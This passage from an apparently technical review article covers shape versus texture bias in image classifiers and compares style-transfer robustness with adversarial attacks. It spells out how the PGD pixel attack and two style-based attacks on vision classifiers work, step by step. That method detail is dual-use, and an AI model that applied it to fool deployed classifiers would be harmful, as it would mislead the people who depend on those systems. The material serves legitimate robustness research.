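They therefore represented each picture by a set of hand-designed features and found the combinations that best separated the 16 categories in unaltered pictures. In that space, they calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is its Semantic Degradation Index:

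SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the SDI is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues blurred pictures to suppress texture and warped them to suppress shape, each at many strengths, then compared results at similar SDI values. All five CNNs lost more accuracy under blur than under warping, which reverses Burgert and colleagues' conclusion.

Calibration is sensible, but other changes may explain the reversed result. Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with warping, which creates no artificial edges, and the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur, which weakens contours as well as texture. At one typical setting, the blur left only 57% of the picture's shape by one of the two shape measures. A CNN that relies on fine contours would do worse on such blurred pictures even if it didn't use texture. The scale is also uncertain because it depends on hand-designed features and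 on up to 512 dimensions fitted to only 800 pictures. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations, models, data and features they used.

In both studies, texture and shape matter for older CNNs, and which matters more depends on how the experimenter removes each cue. Neither study settles which one CNNs rely on more.

### Equal scores for unequal networks

Kim and colleagues point out that shape bias is a ratio, so a network that recognises the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that recognises them in 80% and 20%. The score can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising texture, even if it has not become better at recognising shape.

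The results also depend on which answers are allowed. An ImageNet classifier normally chooses among 1,000 classes, but the cue-conflict test considers only those that belong to its 16 categories. If a network's three highest-scoring classes are rabbit, cat and dog, in that order, the test counts its answer as "cat" instead of "rabbit", because rabbits are not among the categories. With all classes allowed, CNNs on average recognised the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. Restricting the answers raised these figures to 20% and 30%.

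Restricting the answers to 16 classes instead of 1,000 makes little difference for an ordinary ResNet-50, whose shape bias is just under 20% with all classes and 22% with restricted answers. It matters more for some unusual networks. One that had undergone strong adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attacker has altered to cause errors, had a shape bias of 90% with all classes and 74% with restricted answers. However, the restriction keeps the comparison with people fair, because they also had only 16 options.

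Kim and colleagues also asked people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. Of the study's 88 participants, only 22 rated these images, while the other 66 rated a new set. The 22 named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42%. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by Fleiss' kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

People's strong preference for shape may therefore come partly from being unable to tell what the texture is. The exact figures are uncertain because the raters were few and recruited informally. The finding has little bearing on the networks, because the four CNNs in the original experiment classified all the texture pictures correctly before the style transfer. It mainly weakens the comparison between people and networks, since a network can recognize both the shape and the texture in an image where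 a person clearly recognizes only the shape.

### A benchmark with one cue per image

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, which measures sensitivity to each cue separately. It has 20 classes with 300 images each. Ten classes, such as hourglass and iPod, have a distinctive shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry and brain coral, have a distinctive texture. To make the shape images, the researchers isolated the object, blurred its interior and drew the remaining contours in white on black. To make the texture images, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them so that no outline remained.

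Sensitivity gives partial credit when the correct class is near the top of a network's ranking of all 1,000 classes. Each image scores 1 divided by the rank of the correct class, and sensitivity is the average of these scores over all images. If the correct class ranks first, second and fourth in three images, sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or about 0.58.

The table compares these scores with shape bias on cue-conflict images, using restricted answers.

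| Network | Shape bias (%) | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 7 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 22 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 21 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50, photographs and restyled images | 37 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 74 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The BagNet result is a useful check, because a network that sees only tiny patches should recognise textures and fail on outlines. The other rows show that the shape-bias ratio can hide changes in how well a network recognises each cue. Modern training made ResNet-50 much better at recognising shapes, but its shape bias did not rise. Strong adversarial training more than tripled the shape bias, although the network became worse at recognising both shapes and textures.

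The new benchmark also has weaknesses. Its shape images are white outlines on black, which look nothing like photographs. That problem led Geirhos and colleagues to use style transfer, and it remains here, since CNNs recognised 46% of the shape images on average, while people recognised 99%. The benchmark also has no images with conflicting cues. Kim and colleagues divide shape sensitivity by the sum of shape and texture sensitivity and call the result "preference", which compares performance on separate images, such as hourglass outlines and strawberry surfaces. This comparison is useful, but it doesn't show which cue a classifier would follow if the two conflicted.

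REFINED-BIAS was validated by checking whether it detected the expected effects of different training methods. For example, restyled training images were expected to increase the use of shape, and adversarial training was expected to have no particular effect on either cue. REFINED-BIAS matched all of these expectations, while the cue-conflict score and the measures from Burgert and from Tartaglini did not. This is persuasive only if the expectations are correct, and the one about adversarial training is open to dispute. The results also depend on the choice of classes, since none of the shape-promoting methods had a statistically significant effect with less distinctive classes.

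### Does a preference for shape go with higher accuracy?

Kim and colleagues found that the relationship between networks' preference for shape, as measured by the cue-conflict score, and their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs reverses depending on which networks are compared. Among ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, those with a stronger preference for texture were more accurate, but among different architectures trained the same way, those with a stronger preference for shape were more accurate.

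The choice of networks probably explains much of this reversal. Twelve of the 32 ResNet-50s were adversarially trained, which tends to raise shape bias and lower ordinary accuracy. The comparison of CNN architectures included BagNets, which have low accuracy and can hardly use shape. Neither trend shows that changing a network's shape bias would change its accuracy.

A higher relative shape score on REFINED-BIAS was associated with higher accuracy in both comparisons. Among the ResNet-50s, greater sensitivity to texture was also associated with higher accuracy, so the more accurate networks were generally better at using both cues. This second result is more informative because a single ratio can't show an improvement in both.

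### Local parts or global shape?

A network that correctly classifies restyled images must use something other than the original texture. It may recognise whole objects, or it may depend on small parts that survive restyling. *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a test to distinguish the two.

The Disrupted Structure Testbench (DiST) contains 2,400 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, Gram-matrix texture synthesis produced two versions that keep the local patterns but scramble the overall structure. The task is to pick the odd one out of the three pictures. A network's choice is the picture whose final-layer features differ most from those of the other two. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

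On DiST, people picked the original photograph 85.5% of the time, and an ordinary ResNet-50 did so 69.4% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained only on restyled images had the highest cue-conflict score of the networks tested but scored 52.6% on DiST. Large vision transformers did no better than ResNet-50 unless they had been trained without labels. A transformer trained to fill in missing patches scored 93.7%, higher than people did.

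Wen and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs plus restyled images, structure-disrupted images, or both. The disrupted images had separate labels, so the network had to learn to tell them from intact ones. All figures are percentages.

| Added training images | ImageNet, top-1 | Restyled images, top-1 | DiST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 26.1 | 69.4 |
| Restyled | 78.1 | 52.2 | 73.3 |
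| Disrupted | 77.7 | 24.9 | 98.6 |
| Both | 77.8 | 52.2 | 98.7 |

Training on restyled images doubled accuracy on restyled test images but raised the DiST score by only four points. Training on disrupted images raised the DiST score substantially but improved accuracy on restyled images only a little. Recognizing restyled images and scoring well on DiST therefore seem largely independent, and a network can do both.

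Sensitivity maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output, suggest what a network learns from restyled images instead. For a picture of an owl in several styles, the network trained on restyled images was mainly sensitive to the area around one eye, while the network trained on disrupted images was sensitive to most of the owl. An eye looks much the same in many styles, so it is a reliable clue. Such maps can illustrate an explanation with a few pictures, but they can't show how common the pattern is.

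DiST may not measure global structure alone. Both scrambled versions come from the same synthesis method, so a network might pick out the original because the other two share artefacts. This is a particular concern for the 98.6% result, because that network had trained on images made in almost the same way. The test also compares internal features, and a network can represent an object's structure without using it to choose a class.

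Doshi and colleagues avoid most of these problems with "object anagrams". They used a diffusion model to generate 16 square pieces that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network gets credit only if it classifies both pictures correctly. With nine possible animals, guessing would succeed about 1% of the time.

An ordinary ResNet-50 solved 17% of the pairs, and BagNets solved between 1% and 6%. The BagNet result suggests that the edges between neighbouring pieces don't reveal the answer. SigLIP, a vision transformer trained on captioned pictures, solved 78%, while a conventionally trained transformer with similar ImageNet accuracy solved 24%. Training on restyled images substantially raised shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. Across all 86 models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts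 for about 41% of the variation in the other.

An experiment on the transformer DINOv2 supports the view that anagrams require information from across the picture. When Doshi and colleagues let each patch draw information only from patches one or two steps away, the score dropped sharply, especially when they applied this limit in the middle layers. Limiting each patch to more distant patches made little difference.

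DiST and the anagram test rank some networks differently. For example, a medium-sized vision transformer with ordinary training scored below ResNet-50 on DiST but above it on anagrams. Both tests still indicate that training on restyled images does little to help networks recognize global shape, and this conclusion is fairly convincing because the two methods are quite different.

Such training may still reduce the use of texture. An eye is a local shape, and Geirhos and colleagues included contours inside the silhouette in their definition of shape. A network that has switched from recognizing an owl by its fur to recognizing it by its eyes depends less on texture, even though it still doesn't use the owl's overall shape.

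### What a low score can be blamed on

The loss of the original texture is only one possible cause of a low score, even when unstyled reconstructions rule out damage from the decoder. AdaIN also alters colour, smudges small contours and makes the object look more like its background.

Loss of texture alone probably doesn't explain how badly ordinary CNNs do on Stylized-ImageNet. ResNet-50 kept 18% of its top-5 accuracy there (16.4% against 92.9%). When Burgert and colleagues reduced texture with the bilateral filter, accuracy across the 1,000 ImageNet classes averaged 62% of its original level. The experiments aren't strictly comparable, and the filter leaves about half the texture, but the difference is large.

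A low score can also depend partly on the set of restyled images. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 47.6% top-5 accuracy on the restyled copy of ImageNet that Wen and colleagues used, almost three times its score on the original Stylized-ImageNet. The gap could come from differences in the paintings or in how strongly the images were stylized, so scores from different sets are not interchangeable.

A low score also doesn't mean that a network has no information about shape. Hermann and colleagues found plenty of shape information in networks that seldom classified images by shape.

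To find the cause of a failure, a tester has to change one thing at a time. Colour matching can isolate the role of colour. Restyling the background and the object separately tests whether the failure depends on the object's surface. If accuracy drops mainly when the background changes, the classifier may have trouble separating the object from its surroundings, and its use of the object's texture may have little to do with the error.

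## How does restyling differ from a pixel-norm attack?

Researchers who call a classifier "robust" often mean that it withstands pixel-norm attacks. Such an attack searches for the most damaging change to a picture within a fixed limit on pixel differences. The altered picture usually looks the same to a person, but the classifier gives a different answer. Restyling also changes a picture while keeping its label, but the two tests differ in several ways besides strength, and a network can do well on one and badly on the other.

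### How the attack works

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe attack and defence as two halves of one problem. Let x be a photograph, y its label and θ the classifier's weights. The loss L is a number that grows as the classifier gives the correct label less probability. The attacker may add any change δ from a set S of allowed changes and wants the one with the highest loss. The defender wants the weights for which this worst-case loss, averaged over all photographs, is as low as possible:

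min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The part in square brackets is the attack. Adversarial training tries to optimize the whole expression by making new attacks on the training images as the weights change and training on the attacked images.

A norm measures the size of a change and usually defines which changes are allowed. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If three values change by 0.01, −0.02 and 0.02, the ℓ∞ size is 0.02 and the ℓ2 size is √(0.0001 + 0.0004 + 0.0004), or 0.03.

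An ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every value slightly. Researchers usually write it as a fraction of 255, because image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An ℓ2 limit also permits large changes in a few places. With an ℓ2 limit of 3, an attacker could turn three black pixels white, since that changes nine colour values from 0 to 1.

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes as the standard benchmark attack. With an ℓ∞ limit, it works as follows:

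1. Start from a random point within the limit around the photograph.
2. Calculate how a small change to each pixel value would affect the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has passed the limit to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

Suppose a pixel's original value is 100 on the 0–255 scale and the limit is 4, so the value has to stay between 96 and 104. If the attack starts at 102.5 with a step of 1, and a higher value raises the loss each time, the pixel moves to 103.5 and then to 104.5, which the projection reduces to 104. With an ℓ2 limit, the attack scales each step across the whole image to a fixed length and shrinks the total change if it exceeds the limit. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step as large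 as the limit.

PGD may miss the worst allowed change. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Still, accuracy under PGD is only an upper limit on accuracy under the worst allowed change, and a poorly chosen step size or too few rounds can make a classifier look safer than it is.

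### Five differences

| | Pixel-norm attack | Restyled test set |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | Within a fixed limit, such as 4/255 per value | No limit, and usually many times larger |
| Visibility | Faint or invisible | Obvious |
| Dependence on the model | A new search for each classifier | The same images for every classifier |
| What the score measures | Accuracy under the worst change found for each photograph | Average accuracy over randomly chosen styles |
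| Reason for keeping the label | The change is too small to alter what a person sees | The object's layout should still be recognisable |

Geirhos and colleagues chose the paintings for Stylized-ImageNet at random, so a classifier that correctly labels a cat restyled with one painting might still fail with another. A tester can search for a painting that makes the classifier fail, but the test then becomes a style attack.

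Using the same images for every classifier makes scores easy to compare, but it also lets developers tune a model to the test set, deliberately or not. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, point out that an ideal attack avoids this problem because it searches for new weaknesses in each model. However, attacks require more computation. Taori and colleagues ran PGD for 100 rounds per image and had enough computing power to attack most of their models on only a tenth of the test images.

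The small limit also mostly removes the need to check labels, since a cat still looks like a cat after a change nobody can see. Mądry and colleagues use the norm as a stand-in for how similar two images look to people, and say that more comprehensive measures of similarity are an important direction for research. The stand-in works only while the limit is small. Restyling isn't held to such a limit, so a restyled image's label depends on the human or automated checks described earlier.

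### How far outside the limit a restyled image lies

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If each may change by at most 4/255, or about 0.0157, the largest possible ℓ2 change is

√150,528 × 0.0157 ≈ 388 × 0.0157 ≈ 6.1

Now suppose that restyling changes the values by a root mean square of 0.2, or 51 steps on the 0–255 scale. The ℓ2 size of the change is 388 × 0.2, or about 78, nearly 13 times the largest change the attacker could make. The restyled image also exceeds the ℓ∞ limit, because at least one value must have changed by 0.2 or more.

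The shift of 0.2 is illustrative, since the real shift depends on the photograph, the painting and the strength α. But a restyled image would need an average shift below 0.016 to stay within the attacker's limit, and a shift that small would be barely visible.

Mądry and colleagues point out that if a classifier has a low loss for every allowed change, no allowed change will fool it. This guarantee covers only changes in the set S. A classifier that answers "cat" for every picture within 4/255 of a certain cat photograph could still answer "elephant" at 5/255, and it could certainly do so for a cat with elephant skin.

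Robustness to restyling does not guarantee robustness to pixel-norm attacks either. When a classifier correctly labels a restyled cat, we have tested only that one picture. An invisible change to it, or to the original photograph, might still cause an error.

So neither kind of robustness logically implies the other. Training a network to resist one kind of change could still help it resist the other, if the network learns to use features that survive both.

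### Adversarially trained networks on restyled images

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this with ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They used photographs from Caltech-256, which has 257 categories, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. For each dataset, they trained nine networks on attacked images, varying the attack and its strength, and one network normally. They then restyled the test photographs with the method used to make Stylized-ImageNet. None of the networks had trained on restyled images.

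Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, and a network that fits its training data less closely might classify restyled images more accurately for that reason alone. To control for this, Zhang and Zhu included a deliberately underfitted network, trained on unaltered photographs to about the same accuracy as some of the adversarially trained ones.

The table gives results for Caltech-256 in percent. The attack is PGD with a limit of 8/255 and 40 rounds. Zhang and Zhu scored restyled images only if the network had classified the original photograph correctly. The last column multiplies the restyled score by the accuracy on photographs to give a share of all test photographs.

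| Training | Photographs | Attacked photographs | Restyled, if original was right | Both original and restyled right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.3 | 0 | 16.8 | 14.0 |
| Ordinary, underfitted | 69.0 | 0 | 9.8 | 6.7 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ limit 1/255 | 79.1 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 17.5 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 66.4 | 31.2 | 19.8 | 13.1 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 limit 4 | 74.1 | 14.3 | 22.5 | 16.7 |

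All the adversarially trained networks scored higher on restyled images than the ordinary network, and the underfitted network scored lower, so the improvement isn't a side effect of a looser fit.

This advantage is smaller than the restyled scores suggest. A network that classifies fewer photographs correctly is scored on fewer restyled images, and probably on easier ones. Over all Caltech-256 test photographs, the network trained with a limit of 8/255 classified both the photograph and its restyled version correctly slightly less often than the ordinary network. The advantage remains on Tiny ImageNet, at 10.2% against 5.2%.

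Greater resistance to attack also didn't lead to better recognition of restyled images. The network trained with a limit of 1/255 got only 1.7% of the attacked photographs right, but it scored higher on restyled images than the network that got 31.2% right. A little adversarial training may be enough to change which features a network uses, and further training may mostly add resistance to larger attacks.

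Larger networks trained on ImageNet show a similar benefit, at least if they are CNNs. In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) report 20.1% accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet for a ResNet-50 trained against attacks with an ℓ2 limit of 3, compared with 11.4% for an ordinary one. After they retrained part of each network on restyled images, the scores were 64.2% and 36.1%. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) also found that adversarially trained CNNs did better than ordinary ones on restyled images, black-and-white images and silhouettes.

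In *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023) added transformers to the comparison. They used the 17 test sets from the 2021 comparison of people and machines, in which every answer is one of 16 everyday categories. The table shows the percentage of restyled images classified correctly and the percentage of cue-conflict images classified by shape. The adversarially trained networks were trained on attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. WideResNet-50-2 is a wider version of ResNet-50, and XCiT-S12 is a vision transformer about the size of ResNet-50.

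| Network | Restyled images, ordinary training | Restyled images, adversarial training | Shape answers, ordinary training | Shape answers, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 36.0 | 40.6 | 19.6 | 42.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 34.4 | 43.3 | 17.4 | 43.1 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 36.5 | 46.6 | 18.3 | 44.9 |
| XCiT-S12 | 57.8 | 48.8 | 25.6 | 46.8 |

The CNNs gained 5 to 10 points on restyled images, and the widest one nearly reached the human score of 47.1%. The transformer lost 9 points. Its ordinary and adversarially trained versions came from different sources, so other differences in training may have contributed to the loss. One transformer is also too few to generalise from.

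All four networks named the shape much more often after adversarial training, though still far less often than people, who did so for 77.6% of the images. Kim and colleagues doubt that this increase reflects greater use of shape. A comparison by Lu and colleagues gives another reason for caution, because an adversarially trained network grouped pictures internally mainly by the kind of scene, as an ordinary network did. Networks trained on the researchers' "developmental" schedule grouped them by shape.

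### Why the benefit is selective

Gavrikov and colleagues suggest an explanation based on spatial frequency. Texture consists largely of high frequencies, which are rapid changes over a few pixels, while an object's overall shape also requires low frequencies, which are slow changes across the picture. Attacks can fool an ordinary CNN by slightly altering the fine detail it relies on. Adversarial training makes the network rely less on that detail, which is also much of what restyling replaces.

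A test by Zhang and Zhu supports this. They filtered the fine detail out of Caltech-256 photographs that each network had classified correctly. The ordinary network still recognised 15.8% of them, and an adversarially trained one recognised 71.1%. When they kept only the fine detail, the ordinary network recognised 16.5% and the adversarially trained one 3.6%.

The explanation also accounts for some of the drawbacks of adversarial training. In the 2023 comparison, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 did worse than the ordinary one when only high frequencies remained, and its accuracy on low-contrast pictures was 29.3%, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary one. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that stronger adversarial training made networks more vulnerable to random image degradations. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees reduced accuracy by 50%.

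But frequency can't be the whole story. As Gavrikov and colleagues acknowledge, it does not explain why the transformer got worse on restyled images.

### Pixel-norm attacks on networks trained with restyled images

The 2024 study by Gavrikov and Keuper includes both adversarially trained networks and networks trained on restyled images, so it allows a comparison in both directions. All 48 of its main networks are ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet or altered versions of it. The attack is PGD with a limit of 0.5/255, because ordinary networks fail almost completely at larger limits. The restyled images again have 16 categories. All figures are percentages.

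| Training | ImageNet | Restyled images | ImageNet under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 37.1 | 18.4 |
| Adversarial, limit 0.5/255 | 73.7 | 43.9 | 65.1 |
| Adversarial, limit 2/255 | 69.1 | 45.8 | 65.3 |
| Adversarial, limit 8/255 | 54.5 | 40.0 | 52.6 |
| Restyled images only | 60.2 | 90.9 | 12.3 |
| Photographs and restyled images | 74.6 | 91.0 | 22.5 |
| The same, then photographs only | 76.7 | 45.0 | 21.2 |
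| Modern recipe, photographs only | 80.3 | 38.4 | 39.9 |

Each kind of training works best on its own test. Training on restyled images raised accuracy on such images from 37% to 91%, but hardly helped against the attack. The network trained only on restyled images did worse under attack than the ordinary one, partly because it classified fewer unaltered photographs correctly to begin with. It also kept a smaller share of its accuracy under attack (20% versus 24%).

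Training on photographs and restyled images together gained 4 points under attack, compared with 21 points for a modern training recipe that used neither attacks nor style transfer.

Adversarial training improved accuracy on restyled images by up to 9 points. The gain was largest when pixel changes in training were limited to 2/255 and shrank at 8/255, although shape bias kept rising, from 54% to 72%. In the same study, neither accuracy on restyled images nor shape bias tracked accuracy on most other test sets.

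One weakness of the attack is its PGD step size of 2/255. This is four times the limit, so every step pushes a pixel value to one end of its allowed range. Taori and colleagues used steps of 3% of the limit. Smaller steps might have found more damaging changes between the two ends, so the accuracies under attack may be somewhat too high, but this is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 22.5% and 65%.

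Utrera and colleagues found the same pattern with different settings. With a limit of 3/32, apparently in the ℓ2 norm, accuracy under PGD was 52.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on photographs, 39.6% for one trained on restyled images, and 53.9% for one trained on both. With a limit of 3/16, the figures were 34.7%, 25.5% and 38.5%. These limits are also tiny, less than a thirtieth of the 6.1 calculated above, so the results don't show that training on restyled images protects a classifier at the limits researchers usually use for adversarial training.

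The benefit of training on restyled images also depends on the kind of attack. *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection* (2019) attacked an edge-detection network and then tested classifiers on the altered images. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs and restyled images was more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50 to attacks that suppressed or added edges. But under another edge-based attack, a multi-step variant of FGSM, its accuracy was 6 points lower than the ordinary model's.

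The most favourable result comes from a different task, semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel of an image. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that training on street scenes with restyled segments greatly improved a convolutional network's resistance to FGSM. Restyling only 25% or 50% of the segments worked better than restyling all of them.

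However, FGSM is a weak attack, and PGD might have exposed more errors. The transformers trained on restyled scenes especially need a stronger test. Their accuracy initially dropped to about 80% of normal, then hardly changed as the attack's limit increased. A larger limit gives the attacker more options, so a good search should reduce accuracy further. The flat result may mean that FGSM's single step no longer pointed in a harmful direction, rather than that the networks were robust.

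### Which test to use

A pixel-norm attack is the right test for security against an attacker who can alter the image file but has to keep the change small. PGD also requires the attacker to calculate gradients, which normally requires access to the classifier's weights. A classifier that withstands PGD should also withstand most attackers who know less, provided they keep to the same limit. This result is little evidence of security against an attacker who makes visible changes, and it may not even apply to other subtle changes. Zhang and Zhu found that networks trained against small spatial distortions resisted PGD about as poorly as ordinary networks.

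A restyled test set is better than a pixel-norm attack for testing whether a classifier depends on surface appearance. This matters when a change of camera, season or staining method may alter how familiar objects look, without anyone trying to cause errors. The test needs only the classifier's outputs, so it can be run without access to the weights. The average score is a poor guide to security, because an attacker would pick paintings whose styles cause errors rather than choose them at random.

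A model chosen for its robustness to adversarial attacks can perform worse on other kinds of image change. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compared ordinary CLIP with a version made robust to such attacks, using natural variations in images rather than restyling. The robust version did worse in most of the tests, which covered classification, segmentation and answering questions about pictures.

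## What happens when the style is chosen to fool the classifier?

A classifier can have good average accuracy on a restyled test set and still do badly on some styles. Moreno-Vera, Medina and Poco (2023), in *WSAM*, applied 20,000 random styles to the same 100 photographs and ranked the styles by the classifier's accuracy. A network trained without restyled images lost accuracy drastically under some of them. The same architecture stayed much more accurate when trained on restyled images.

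Each point in that ranking uses one style for all 100 photographs, but an attacker can choose a different style for each. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of randomly restyled pictures right, and an attacker tries 20 styles on every picture. If the errors were independent, the classifier would get only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of the pictures right in all 20 styles. The real figure would be higher because some pictures are easy to classify in any style, but it would still be below the 90% measured with random styles.

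A style attack replaces these random attempts with a search. It can use the same loss as a pixel-norm attack, but it searches over the numbers that describe the style. If E is an encoder, D a decoder and a an allowed change to the encoded features, the attacker wants

max over a in A of L(θ, D(a(E(x))), y)

The set A replaces the pixel limit, so its definition largely determines how strong the attack is and whether the object stays recognisable.

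### Restyled cats and a commercial classifier

An early experiment, described in Prabhu's *Cats to crazy quilts* (2018) and in a paper titled "Art-attack", fooled a classifier without any search. Prabhu applied the same texture to 200 cat photographs, at a strength of only 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1, and submitted them to IBM's Watson image-recognition service. Watson misclassified 195 of them. For more than half of the 200, its top answer was "crazy quilt", "camouflage", "mosaic" or "patchwork".

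The change could also be abrupt. For one cat, Watson was at least 97% confident up to a strength of 0.1, but at 0.15 its top answers were "cellophane", "moth" and "invertebrate". Prabhu found the pictures restyled at these two strengths virtually indistinguishable by eye, although their pixel values differed by up to 0.125 (about 32/255), eight times the common limit of 4/255.

Prabhu wanted this to show how unclear the notion of a true label is, not to introduce a new attack. He asked whether a restyled cat should still count as a cat. Watson returned general tags instead of choosing from a fixed set of animals, so "patchwork" may be a reasonable tag for a cat with a patchwork surface. Prabhu also suggested using the strength of the restyling as a "semantic epsilon", a limit on the change in style instead of the change in pixels.

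### Adding texture from the target class

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, combined style transfer with an attack on the classifier. Their texture attack aims for a particular wrong class:

1. Among images of the target class, find the one whose features are closest to those of the photograph. This image supplies the texture.
2. Measure the texture of both pictures with Gram matrices from VGG-19.
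3. Change the photograph's pixels to reduce a weighted sum of two losses. One is the difference in texture, and the other falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the target class.
4. Stop after 14 small steps. A stronger version runs up to three rounds of 14 and stops early if confidence in the target class exceeds 0.9.

The Gram matrices differ from the usual ones in pairing channels from two adjacent layers:

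G(i, j) = Σₖ Fᵐ(i, k) × U(Fⁿ)(j, k)

Here m is the shallower layer, n is the deeper one, and U enlarges the deeper layer's maps to match the size of the shallower layer's. An entry is large if a fine pattern and a coarser one occur in the same places. Bhattad and colleagues found that comparing channels across layers produced more natural-looking pictures than comparing them within a single layer.

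The attack uses no content loss term, because it starts from the photograph instead of noise and stops before the objects change much. Bhattad and colleagues warn that without careful control the image ends up looking like artwork.

How natural the result looks also depends on which image supplies the texture. A randomly chosen image left clearly visible traces, a random image of the target class left fewer, and the closest image of that class gave the most natural results.

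The attack produced the intended wrong answer for about 98% of images on ResNet-50 and over 99% on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19. Bhattad and colleagues take this as further evidence that texture is crucial to classification. But the search adjusts pixels directly, so the second loss may also add ordinary adversarial noise. The high success rate so far doesn't show that the borrowed texture caused the errors.

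The results against adversarial training are also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Images made to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-152 only 2.1% of the time, or 6.9% with the strongest version of the attack. Pixel attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time. None of these images were made to fool the defended network, so the test gives little evidence of how well it would resist a style attack designed for it.

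### Rescaling the feature channels

The 2020 feature-space attack by Xu and colleagues targeted defended networks. It builds on AdaIN, which copies each channel's mean and spread from a style image, but it searches for values that make the classifier fail.

The attack first needs a decoder that can turn altered features into a natural-looking picture. Xu and colleagues trained one on pairs of images from the same class, on the assumption that two pictures of the same kind of object differ mainly in style. The encoder is the first part of VGG-19. With encoder and decoder fixed, the attacker may apply any change from this set:

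A = { a : a(B) = e^(s_c) × (B − μ_c) + e^(m_c) × μ_c, with |s_c| ≤ ε and |m_c| ≤ ε for every channel c }

B is a feature value in channel c, and μ_c is that channel's mean. The attacker chooses s_c and m_c, which rescale the channel's spread and mean, and ε limits how far. When the attacker will accept any wrong answer, ε is ln 1.5, so both can grow to 1.5 times their original size or shrink to two-thirds of it. When the attacker wants a particular class, ε is ln 2, so both can double or halve.

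The channel in the AdaIN example has values 1, 3, 5 and 7, with a mean of 4. If the attacker raises the spread by half and cuts the mean to two-thirds of its original value, the values become −1.83, 1.17, 4.17 and 7.17. They are still in the same order and evenly spaced, which is why the layout mostly survives.

The search adjusts all the s_c and m_c by gradient steps to lower the classifier's confidence in the right answer while keeping the decoded picture's features close to the altered ones. For CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the encoder stops at a layer with 128 channels, so the attacker controls 256 numbers, compared with 3,072 in a pixel attack on the same picture.

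The table gives accuracy in percent for three networks adversarially trained against pixel attacks. The first used the method of Mądry and colleagues, and TRADES is a later variant. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Network | Unaltered | PGD | Unstyled reconstruction | Style attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry's method | 77.84 | 41.43 | 77.35 | 7.05 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.97 | 54.02 | 84.01 | 8.64 |
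| SVHN, adversarial training with domain adaptation | 84.84 | 52.84 | 84.81 | 2.56 |

Reconstructing pictures with the encoder and decoder alone lowered the first network's accuracy by only half a point, so the decoder's imperfections can't explain the fall to 7.05%. The size of the pixel changes can't explain it either. Reconstruction changed some pixel values by about 0.19, six times as much as PGD did, and hardly affected accuracy. The style attack changed pixel values by up to about 0.27. It succeeded because it changed the features in a harmful direction.

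The results show that a classifier can resist PGD and still have almost no resistance to a search over style. They don't show that style attacks are stronger than pixel attacks in general, and Xu and colleagues say they did not set out to prove their attack superior. A limit of a factor of 1.5 on feature statistics can't be compared directly with a pixel limit of a few 255ths, and a tighter style limit would have left more accuracy. The defences tested were also those of 2020.

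### Training, detection and other defences

Xu and colleagues tried adversarial training with style attacks as a defence. They trained four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 images. The table gives clean accuracy and the attack success rate, both in percent. The colour attack shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image.

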